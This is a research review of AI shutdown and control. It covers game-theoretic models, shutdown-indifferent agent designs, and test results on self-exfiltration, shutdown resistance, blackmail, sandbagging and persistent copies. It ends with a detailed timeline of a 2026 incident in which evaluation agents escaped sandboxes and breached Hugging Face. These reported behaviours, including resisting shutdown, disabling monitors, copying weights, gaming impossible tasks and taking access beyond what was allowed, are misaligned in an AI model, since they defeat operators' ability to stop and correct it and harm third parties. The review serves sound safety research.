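Raising the risk of being stopped at each step from 1% to 5% increases the chance of an attempt from 33% to 60% but makes a successful attempt less likely. If the operators also halve the agent's odds of success, it waits longer for a good opportunity, and they usually stop it before one arrives. However, a 5% risk per step also ends an honest agent's run after about 20 steps on average. The calculation also treats failed attempts as harmless. If a failed attempt could still destroy something valuable, the increase in attempts might outweigh the fall in successes.

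Another argument is that a credible kill switch can improve the behavior of agents whose goals are still misaligned. Suppose each hour of harmful activity has an independent 1% chance of being noticed. The total chance is about 38% after two days and 99.9% after a month, so an agent with a long plan can't count on staying hidden. It has to make people less likely to use the switch once they notice, either by behaving so acceptably that nobody wants to stop it or by making a stop too disruptive or impossible. If operators can always use the switch with little disruption, the agent has fewer ways to avoid a stop other than behaving well.

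A decisive step may take less than two days, which weakens this argument. At the same 1% chance of detection an hour, an agent that needs ten minutes has less than a 0.2% chance of being noticed before it finishes. A credible switch may therefore discourage slow plans while making quick or well-hidden ones more attractive. The two-day and one-month figures also depend on each hour carrying an independent chance of detection. An agent that has found a blind spot in the monitoring may be no more likely to have been caught after a hundred hours than after one.

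Evidence is limited on how current models respond when they are about to be stopped. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. After the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply.

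Announcing a shutdown led some models to resist. But they had a task to finish and, at first, no instruction to put the shutdown ahead of it, so unclear instructions are a more likely explanation than a calculation about survival. None of the models had a harmful plan that it could have carried out sooner.

### The fear of moving second

An agent's expectations about its operators matter because the operators also have expectations about the agent. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Salib and Goldstein cite, the economist Thomas Schelling described how such expectations can reinforce each other. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling's concern was nuclear war, where a country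 might launch a surprise attack mainly because it feared suffering one.

Salib and Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to humans and AI systems. Each side can attack the other, meaning that it tries to disempower it permanently, or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting a system down or retraining it. Their payoffs, with the AI systems' first, are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
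|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law contributes to it by treating AI systems as property, which their owners may delete at will with the state's support.

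They find that a right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. In their model, such a right works by transferring some value from humans to AI systems, and humans would always be tempted to take that value back. The right also works only for some payoffs. If a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer is both large enough to satisfy the AI systems and small enough for the humans to accept.

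They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. Humans might, for example, give an AI system computing power in exchange for a new medical treatment, and both would gain. As the trades continued, their combined value would exceed what either side could get by attacking, and an attack would end the trade. In Saklakov's terms, trade raises the value of compliance. If it doubled the reward per step, compliance at a 1% risk would be worth 100.5 to the agent, more than the 99 it would get from seizing control with certain success and no losses.

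However, trade may only postpone the attack. If an agent trades because it is too weak to take what it wants, contract rights give it a reason to wait, and the property it accumulates may improve its odds. Salib and Goldstein reply in part that humans could remain useful trading partners for longer than many people expect, even to systems that outperform them at everything, because each side can still specialize in what it does relatively well. They limit the argument to moderately powerful systems, because very powerful ones might need nothing from humans, and humans can switch off weak ones, a group in which they include today's systems. They also acknowledge that games with different payoffs could describe the situation instead.

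In Saklakov's game, the human can trust the AI system or preempt it, and the system can cooperate or fight. He argues that peace can be stable only if fighting would leave the system worse off. Otherwise, either the system attacks, or the human foresees the attack and shuts it down first. An aligned system meets this condition because it gives enormous weight to avoiding harm to humans.

The theorem has a gap, because Saklakov keeps the system's incentive to fight the same whether or not the human trusts it, even though that incentive came from the risk of a shutdown. In his model, a human who completely trusts the system never shuts it down, so p is zero, compliance is worth 100, and seizing control is worth at most 99. Complete trust would therefore remove the reason for the conflict.

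That peace would be very fragile, though, because it depends on the system earning the same reward per step under human control as it would on its own. If freedom gave it 2% more, a seizure certain to succeed without loss would be worth about 101, and the system would gain by it even if nobody ever intended to stop it. The comparison with the burglar also fails here. Reassuring the burglar helps because he would rather leave, but reassurance does much less for an agent whose goals require things that humans won't let it have.

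The theorem also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but Saklakov argues in the same paper that checking an advanced system's incentives could be computationally intractable. He acknowledges that operators who can't check may preempt a system that would never have fought. They may also trust one that is waiting for better odds.

Salib and Goldstein's model depends on attackers having an advantage over defenders. That advantage would be smaller if operators could still halt an agent and restore their systems after it had acted. In nuclear strategy, a country that can retaliate after a surprise attack has less reason to strike first, and its enemy has less to gain by striking. Similarly, operators who can recover from an agent's attack are under less pressure to shut down every suspicious agent immediately. They can deter attacks by keeping both the risk to compliant agents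 and the odds of a successful attack low.

### Agents that would accept a stop

An agent has a reason to act before it can be stopped only if being stopped would make it worse off by its own standards. Thorstad doubts that this is true of as many agents as the literature on shutdown tends to assume. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to keep its off-switch from being pressed. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down gives the agent information. An agent that cares to some extent about what people want, even if it isn't perfectly aligned, should infer from an urgent request that carrying on may be disastrous, and may then prefer to stop.

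This reply leaves fewer kinds of agents to worry about, but it gives no reason to worry less about those. A hostile agent that already treats its operators' wishes as an obstacle learns from an urgent request to stop only that it has little time left. Some researchers therefore want to build agents that lose nothing by being stopped.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The developers would place the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. They would make the inner one deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would be enough to escape from it. Just outside the inner sandbox would be a button that shuts the system down. If unrestricted web access is one of the dangers, for example, visiting a particular website could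 trigger the shutdown. A system too weak to reach the button would do the useful work instead.

If this succeeded, front-loading would benefit the operators, because the system would value switching itself off above any other step and would do so as early as it could.

Conitzer shows that the plan works under four assumptions, which he calls rather strong. The level of ability needed to escape the inner sandbox must be lower than any dangerous level. Developers must test a system at a level between the two before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger systems. He thinks each assumption could fail. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability, abilities may increase suddenly, and people may respond to a shutdown by making the button harder to reach and trying again.

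The assumption that the system presses the button immediately matters most when the stop comes late. Conitzer worries that a system able to shut itself down might delay, and might first make large changes in the world to be certain that the shutdown would succeed. A system trained to complete all its objectives might finish its other work before shutting down. More fundamentally, a hostile agent is one whose training produced goals that the developers didn't intend. If they can't reliably give it the goals they want, they may also fail to give it the goal of shutting down.

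*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it will switch itself off instead of working. Conitzer expects that developers could get such a system to soon give up on reaching the button and turn to its task. But he also describes a case in which people come to depend on the system and it reaches the button years later.

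*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) aims to make agents indifferent to shutdown rather than make them want it. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent might prefer earning ten coins in an hour to earning five, but it would have no preference between either of these and any outcome that lasts two hours. According to *The Shutdown Problem*, another account of the proposal, the intended result is that the agent won't sacrifice anything to make a later shutdown more likely than an earlier one.

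In Saklakov's model, such an agent would not seize control. For any given length of life, it loses C and one step's reward by seizing control and gains nothing, because the only benefit is a longer life. The chance of being stopped does not affect this comparison, so a threatened shutdown would neither deter nor provoke the agent. If its operators became suspicious, that would give it no reason to take its decisive step sooner.

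Early training results are encouraging but come from simple settings. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Carissa Cullen and colleagues, 2026) extends the training to more agents and to language models. Thorstad describes their experiments in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The trained agents scored close to the maximum both for collecting coins in whatever time they had and for showing no preference about how long the game lasted.

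Thorstad objects that this indifference makes agents much less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, even if the longer game offers far more coins, so it may pass up many coins that its user wanted. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful.

Indifference to shutdown also removes only one motive for seizing control. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs may still prefer a day with more computing power to a day with less. If it could get more computing power by disabling a monitor, its indifference wouldn't deter it, because it would be choosing between two days of the same length. Its operators could then switch it off without a struggle, but they might be too late to prevent the damage.

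## Copying itself out, disabling monitors and other decisive steps

An agent could put itself beyond correction by disabling a monitor, copying its weights to a computer its developer doesn't control, setting up access or copies that keep working after it is stopped, or destroying something its operators need for recovery. The objection to late stops assumes that the agent can finish such a step before anyone halts it. That is plausible for deleting a database, which takes seconds, but less plausible for copying out a large model, which takes longer and creates traffic that people can notice.

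Researchers separately test whether a model can complete a step when told to (ability) and whether it takes the step unasked (willingness). The evidence on ability is more recent and more consistent. Most of the evidence on willingness comes from invented scenarios, many run on models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Copying the weights out

A developer usually controls every machine its model runs on, so it can halt the model. After a self-exfiltration, the developer can still switch off, retrain or patch its own copy, but this doesn't affect the escaped copy. Deleting the escaped copy requires finding it, and nobody can be sure that there is only one.

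The transfer is only part of the work, because the copy also needs suitable hardware and software before it can run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research told models to break into another machine on a test network and install a working language model there. The whole process took 30 to 60 minutes per copy. The largest model copied was about 119 gigabytes, which takes about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, and longer if the operators cap outgoing data.

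Newer models did much better than older ones:

| Model | Released | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

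The models in the table had to copy a different model, because their own weights sit on their developers' servers. The researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it installs a model on a machine it has broken into. The test didn't include the additional step of stealing its own weights from Anthropic.

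Models with public weights did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. In one run, it spread from its first machine to three others in different countries, with each new copy attacking the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept producing another at that pace, there would be 32 after four and a half hours. Real growth would be slower because many attempts fail. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target but only 9% and 6% on the next two.

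The targets were also easy. Each had one deliberate weakness, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The targets had none of the defenses a company would normally have. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, described such environments as "like soft jelly in many cases". He argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very conspicuous.

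Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the chance of detection were constant over time, an agent that needed an hour to copy itself out would have only about a 0.3% chance of being noticed before it finished. But that median covers intrusions of every kind, and a company that monitors large outgoing transfers might notice the copying within minutes. An agent's chance of finishing before it is stopped therefore depends heavily on whether anyone watches the traffic.

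The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, breaks replication into smaller tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it, and keeping access to it. Each model tried each task ten times. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

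A model that averages 60% on separate tasks can have a much lower chance of replicating, because it has to complete every stage. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages and the results were independent, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. The models did worse at the later stages, installing the model and keeping access. AISI warns that its tasks are simplified and that the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to remain undetected.

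Anthropic published newer results in October 2026. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to do so, but Anthropic said that small models might be only months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. A smaller model is quicker to copy and can run in more places, but it would also be less capable.

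While these abilities have grown, developers have given them less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it as one. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release.

Evidence that models would copy themselves out unprompted is older, and the results depend on the scenario. In December 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told they would be replaced. The same month, Greenblatt and colleagues reported much higher rates for Claude 3 Opus after training it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights in 35% to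 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

That difference suggests that a model's behavior can depend heavily on what it expects to happen to it, but it doesn't show how often a model would form such an expectation in ordinary use. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had no evidence in December 2025 of models spontaneously trying to replicate, even though their measured ability to replicate had grown so much.

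### Disabling monitors and shutdown mechanisms

Disabling a monitor delays detection of whatever the agent does next, and disabling an off-switch means the agent takes longer to stop. Either step can take only seconds if the agent already has the necessary permissions. If it doesn't, getting them takes most of the time, and the attempt may raise an alarm.

Operators can usually reverse this kind of step once they notice it, by restarting the monitor or cutting the power another way. The step becomes decisive if the agent uses the interval to do something they can't reverse. They also can't recover a record of what happened while the monitor was off, so they may not know what else they need to repair.

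The best-known tests of willingness are Palisade's shutdown experiments, which include the math-problem test by Schlatter and colleagues. Resistance varied widely between models and instructions, which the overall rates don't show. Grok 4 resisted far more persistently than the others. According to Thorstad, it resisted 67% of the time even after researchers told it to shut down even if this interfered with its task. When they added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

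Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for stricter wording, in which Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the wording of its instructions and their position in the prompt, so these figures may come from different versions of the test. Either way, a single resistance rate for Grok 4 would be misleading.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, then tried to find out why models resisted shutdown. For *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the action that led to shutdown.

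| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

In many of the other 93% of runs, the model's actions were harmless, such as trying to submit or save its answers before the shutdown. But in some runs where the researchers had told it to allow shutdown, it tried to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Its written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the math problems or avoid losing its work.

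The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. The last two conditions support this conclusion, because a model that strongly valued its own survival should have resisted both being wiped and being shut down after finishing the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clarified instructions. But the researchers didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they acknowledged that models might still have a mild preference for staying on.

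A perfect score in 1,000 runs is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. A million similar sessions could then produce as many as 3,000 failures. This matters more for decisive steps than for ordinary errors, because a single decisive step may do lasting damage.

Gemini often suspected that the situation was artificial. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This share rose to 89% when the researchers had warned it in advance. One researcher compared Gemini to an escape room player who is told that taking a key will end the game early and assumes that getting around this is the real puzzle. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may behave differently when it believes a shutdown is real.

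A critic in the discussion of the DeepMind results replied that the explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is following the same reasoning that makes self-preservation useful for almost any goal. Clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning in one case without removing it, and operators can't write a separate instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers answered that users can add limits in plain language to a goal set in the prompt, which makes it much easier to control than a goal the model carries from task to task.

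An agent that disables its off-switch to finish a spreadsheet is as hard to stop as one that does it to survive. The motive matters more when operators choose a remedy, because better instructions should help with the first agent but may not help with the second, or with a hostile one.

Thorstad raises other objections to drawing broad conclusions from Palisade's results. The results come from a single type of task in which shutdown prevented no serious harm, and after the first clarification, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. He regards the other twelve models' results as possible evidence against widespread resistance.

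Anthropic's June 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment placed models inside fictional companies, where they could act against people who were about to replace them or who stood in the way of their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages from the study showing that models from every major provider tested were willing to do some harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage. If a supervisor decides whether to shut a model down, blackmailing that supervisor is also a way of disabling the off-switch. It is easier to reverse than a technical attack, because the supervisor can ignore the threat or tell a colleague.

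The blackmail in this study is harder to explain by a conflict between instructions. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quoted a passage about a version in which the models had no assigned goal and their replacement had exactly the same aims. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it, while others distrusted the claim about the replacement's aims. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup.

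The scenarios were still contrived. Anthropic said it knew of no such behavior in real use, but it wrote this a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

A model could also mislead its overseers without tampering with a monitor, by performing badly on purpose so that they underestimate it, which is called sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated checks. When it searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests, it found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed sandbagging that didn't show in their written reasoning.

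### Access and copies that outlast a stop

An agent can survive a stop without copying its weights outside the company. It might start a second copy of itself on the company's own machines, create a secret account, or leave instructions for a later session to follow. Operators who halt the agent they can see may then believe they have fully stopped it.

Starting extra copies can be quicker than self-exfiltration because the software is already in place. It may also be easier to undo. If the copies depend on the developer's servers to run the model, the developer can stop them all at once by switching off the model. That would also interrupt every legitimate user, so a developer may hesitate without strong evidence.

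Unless operators can disable all of an agent's copies and accounts at once, they have to find each one separately, and missing even one could let the agent resume. If they have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they will find all of them about 59% of the time when there are five, but only about 12% of the time when there are twenty.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Lab, describes a test of this kind. The researchers put 21 model versions in charge of an online service while an automated process kept shutting down its running copies. To succeed, the model had to start a separate copy that the process didn't affect. Fourteen never did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of its runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%.

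Far more of the models, eighteen in all, started extra copies at least once, but many put the copies where the process would shut them down too. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, created copies in every run but never escaped. Some models also created many more copies than they needed, so even an agent that fails to survive a shutdown can leave its operators a lot to clean up.

The test is stronger evidence of ability than of willingness. The model's instructions were that its main job was to keep the service available and that it must respond if copies disappeared. Starting another copy was a reasonable way to follow them, and a human engineer might have done the same. The test would be better evidence of hostility if the instructions had forbidden new copies, or if the task had not been to keep the service running.

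The same report shows how an ordinary agent can keep changes after a restart. Agents ran for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using OpenClaw, a program that lets an agent edit its own files. They stored what they learned in several places, including notes, program code and the file that sets out their basic character. Restarting such an agent does not return it to its original state unless the operators also restore those files.

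In that experiment, the changes happened to be beneficial. The researchers gave four models a file that one agent had rewritten and tried to trick each with 30 attacks. All four resisted at least slightly better than before, and a third of the attacks succeeded against the weakest, down from just over half. But a harmful change would persist in the same way, and it would be harder to find because it could be stored in many kinds of places.

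An agent can also gain access beyond its assigned environment. According to Futurism, Anthropic reported in 2026 that a preview of its Claude Mythos model had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and messaged a researcher. The model did not copy its weights, as Air and colleagues point out, but the episode shows that a model can reach a position from which it could take other steps.

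### Destroying data and acting on the physical world

Destroying data can leave operators unable to restore their systems or find out what happened. It can happen extremely fast, as in the PocketOS case. How much they can recover depends mainly on whether they have a recent copy that the agent couldn't reach. To make the loss permanent, an agent must also find and delete the backups, which takes longer and gives monitoring more chances to detect it.

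An agent may need less than a second to send a command to open a valve or shut down a power plant, but the damage may take minutes or days to develop. Halting the agent alone would not reverse the command, though a person on site might still be able to intervene before the damage is done. After that, repairs depend on spare parts and skilled workers, and any deaths would be permanent.

Many destructive actions are not decisive steps. An agent that ruins a factory's stock has done irreversible harm, but its operators can still switch it off and prevent further losses. Destroying the only usable backup is worse in that it also makes every later deletion permanent.

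Tests provide less evidence about AI agents physically harming people than about agents copying themselves or resisting shutdown. In the most extreme scenarios of Anthropic's 2025 study, some models took actions that could have led to a person's death. The scenarios were fictional and designed to leave the models few alternatives, and they don't show how a model would behave with control of real equipment.

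AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly available tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read and analyze data, with the sharpest increase in the final month. These tools have ordinary uses, but they also let an agent move money within seconds, and the owner may not be able to recover it.

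### What the tests leave out about timing

This evidence shows that some models can take decisive steps and that some do so in certain tests. The objection to late stops also depends on models taking these steps before they are stopped, because they expect to be stopped. The tests were designed for other purposes and provide little evidence about whether models do this.

In Palisade's shutdown experiment, the model triggered the shutdown by asking for the next problem, so it was under no time pressure and could do anything else first. Anthropic's blackmail scenario did have a deadline, and a model that wanted to prevent the shutdown had to act before 5 p.m. Anthropic noted that the threat in its experiment was imminent, and that models might also act against more distant threats.

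In one successful run of Shanghai AI Lab's test, the model first tried to replace the copies that the process was shutting down, and started a separate copy only after this failed. It was reacting to shutdowns that had already begun, whereas a front-loading agent would have prepared the separate copy before the first shutdown. A single run can't show what models usually do, though, and this model was following instructions to keep a service online. According to the same report, a more serious threat of termination raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 0% to 70%. That comparison is about how serious the threat was, so it doesn't show whether the model would act sooner if it expected the threat sooner.

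None of these tests both varies the expected time of a stop and records the order in which a model acts. A test that did both could use a simulated company in which the model has a list of ordinary tasks and an opportunity to disable a monitor. The monitor would be a dummy, so disabling it would do no harm. In some runs, the model would have no reason to expect a stop. In others, it would learn that a stop was coming in exactly an hour, or that one might come at any moment, with an average wait of either 20 minutes or three hours. The researchers would record whether and when the model disabled the monitor, and what it had done before then.

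Under the scheduling rules, an agent with a fixed hour and enough time for every step has no reason to change the order of its steps. If a stop can come at any moment, the order should depend on how soon the agent expects it. In the earlier example with a 20-minute decisive step, the best order changed when the average time until a stop was about 42 minutes. That agent should therefore put the minor step first when the average is 20 minutes and the decisive step first when it is three hours. A test that found no such change would be evidence against the idea that current models plan around a stop in this way.

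Honest models might also rearrange their work when time is short, so the test would need a comparison. Researchers could include a harmless task that takes as long as disabling the monitor and is just as useful for the model's assignment. If the model did both earlier when a stop became more likely, it would just be hurrying, but if it only disabled the monitor earlier, that would be evidence of front-loading.

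If a model disables the monitor in 2% of runs, 1,000 runs in one condition would produce only about 20 sequences to compare, which may be too few. Researchers could raise the rate by giving the model a goal that conflicts with the monitor, but critics could then reasonably say that the prompt had supplied the motive. Telling the model the time of the stop might also make it suspect a test, as Gemini did. It may be better to let the model find the time in background documents, as Anthropic did with its e-mails, and to check its reasoning for signs of suspicion.

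A model that often disabled the monitor might do so at times unrelated to when a stop was expected. That would be dangerous, but a late stop would sometimes still come before the decisive step, as it does when an agent causes sudden harm by accident. If the model consistently disabled the monitor just before a stop became likely, reacting somewhat faster would help much less.

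## How harm built up in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face has the best record so far of when agents did harm outside a staged scenario and how quickly people reacted. OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, published a technical report in August 2026 with a table of events timed to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents wrote to one another and why. Two of the investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. Times below are in UTC.

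### An evaluation with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sealed environments without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products because it wanted to see the models' full ability.

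The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents given such tasks started looking for other ways to pass. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents were misaligned because they pursued a passing score by means their operators had ruled out. Whether they were also hostile depends on whether they planned to evade the people who might stop them.

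### Six weeks of warnings

The first chance to intervene came in May. Agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and by May 26 they had found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using the server as a message board and that agents had gone online without permission.

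*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of the persistent model's training to June 11, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The model could access the server and its messages during training. OpenAI later found that the model's probing of off-limits systems had increased during one training run, where such shortcuts sometimes earned a reward. Some of the harm from leaving the problem alone in May was therefore in what the model had learned, which clearing the server could not remove.

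On the evening of June 26, agents gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Detection took at most a little over a day, but the agents kept their access for another eight days.

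The agents lost access only because they overloaded the server, which became unavailable late on July 4. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control, so they took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a new server without the old messages and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand how important the message board was.

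Evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, less than two days after the new server had come online, agents reached the internet again. By that evening they had set up a new message board, where 53 agents posted more than 1,100 messages within three hours of the first one.

### Two days inside Hugging Face

On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Another step succeeded at 4:38 a.m. on July 11, when a Hugging Face server returned internal information it should have kept private. Less than half an hour later, live credentials for the company's systems were on the board.

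At 4:07 p.m. that day, an agent ran its own command on one of Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling that one machine to having administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together.

At around 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but because so many stopped at once, they suspect an outside process killed the agents before their budgets ran out.

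The coordinators' disappearance worked like an accidental partial stop. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still did serious harm. They collected more credentials that afternoon, joined Hugging Face's private network at about 11 p.m. and downloaded private source code about two hours later. The agents had held the key to that network since the evening of July 11, before the coordinators disappeared. Halting most of a group, even its leaders, may therefore prevent much less harm than one would expect from the number of agents halted.

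Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. By then, they had run code on 41 of its production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They had also proposed a change to the company's source code, which never took effect.

### Material that outlasted the cut-off

Hugging Face's action did not affect the access the agents had gained inside OpenAI. Earlier on July 13, the agents had taken administrator control of the rebuilt package server by stealing the key it used to sign administrator credentials. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

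On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found the stolen key and code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone with access could read. The new agents used the key to create new credentials and regain administrator access. OpenAI notes that agents with this ability did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server. Stopping every agent from the first attack would not have closed this route unless responders had also replaced the key or removed what those agents had left behind.

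An alert about unusual activity reached OpenAI at 12:03 p.m., and responders began stopping the evaluation at 5:37 p.m. Most of the day's escalation happened between those times. By 2:43 p.m., agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, though OpenAI does not report that they used those credentials to disable it. By 3:59 p.m., the agents had full control of an underlying machine, and at 4:48 p.m. they created a new administrator account.

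On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and blocked the evaluation from running. They also asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. By then, a week had passed since the breach, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

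Stopping the model itself took longer. OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model on July 25. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family.

### What earlier stops would have averted

The table compares five possible stops. In the first two rows, "lasting" means that OpenAI does not resume the evaluations until it has dealt with both the server and the agents' behavior.

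| Stop | What agents had already done | What the stop would have averted |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, lasting | Reached the internet and taken control of OpenAI's package server | The server outage and the whole Hugging Face attack |
| July 5, lasting | Also overloaded the server | The whole Hugging Face attack and the later attacks on OpenAI's systems |
| July 11, noon | Obtained Hugging Face credentials and some internal information | Control of Hugging Face's machines and clusters, and the theft of its source code |
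| July 13, noon | Done nearly all the harm at Hugging Face and retaken OpenAI's server | The July 19 attack, if responders also dealt with the stolen key |
| July 20, as happened | Also read hundreds of OpenAI's secrets and taken over some of its machines | Any further harm, of unknown size |

The first two rows depend heavily on the word "lasting". OpenAI's intervention on July 5 was fairly thorough, yet agents were back on the internet within three days. If staff had halted the run on June 27, repaired the server and started again, they might only have delayed the attack.

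Some of the harm built up gradually. The number of agents on the message board grew to about 1,200 over five days, and the agents collected credentials and data from Hugging Face for about two days. Stopping the agents at any point in that period would have prevented some of this harm.

The agents gained access in jumps. The largest were the return to the internet on July 8, the first leak from a Hugging Face server early on July 11, and the first command run on one of Hugging Face's machines that afternoon. Other agents then copied each success. After an agent confirmed the first leak, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Harm therefore rose with each jump in access and kept rising between jumps, faster after each one.

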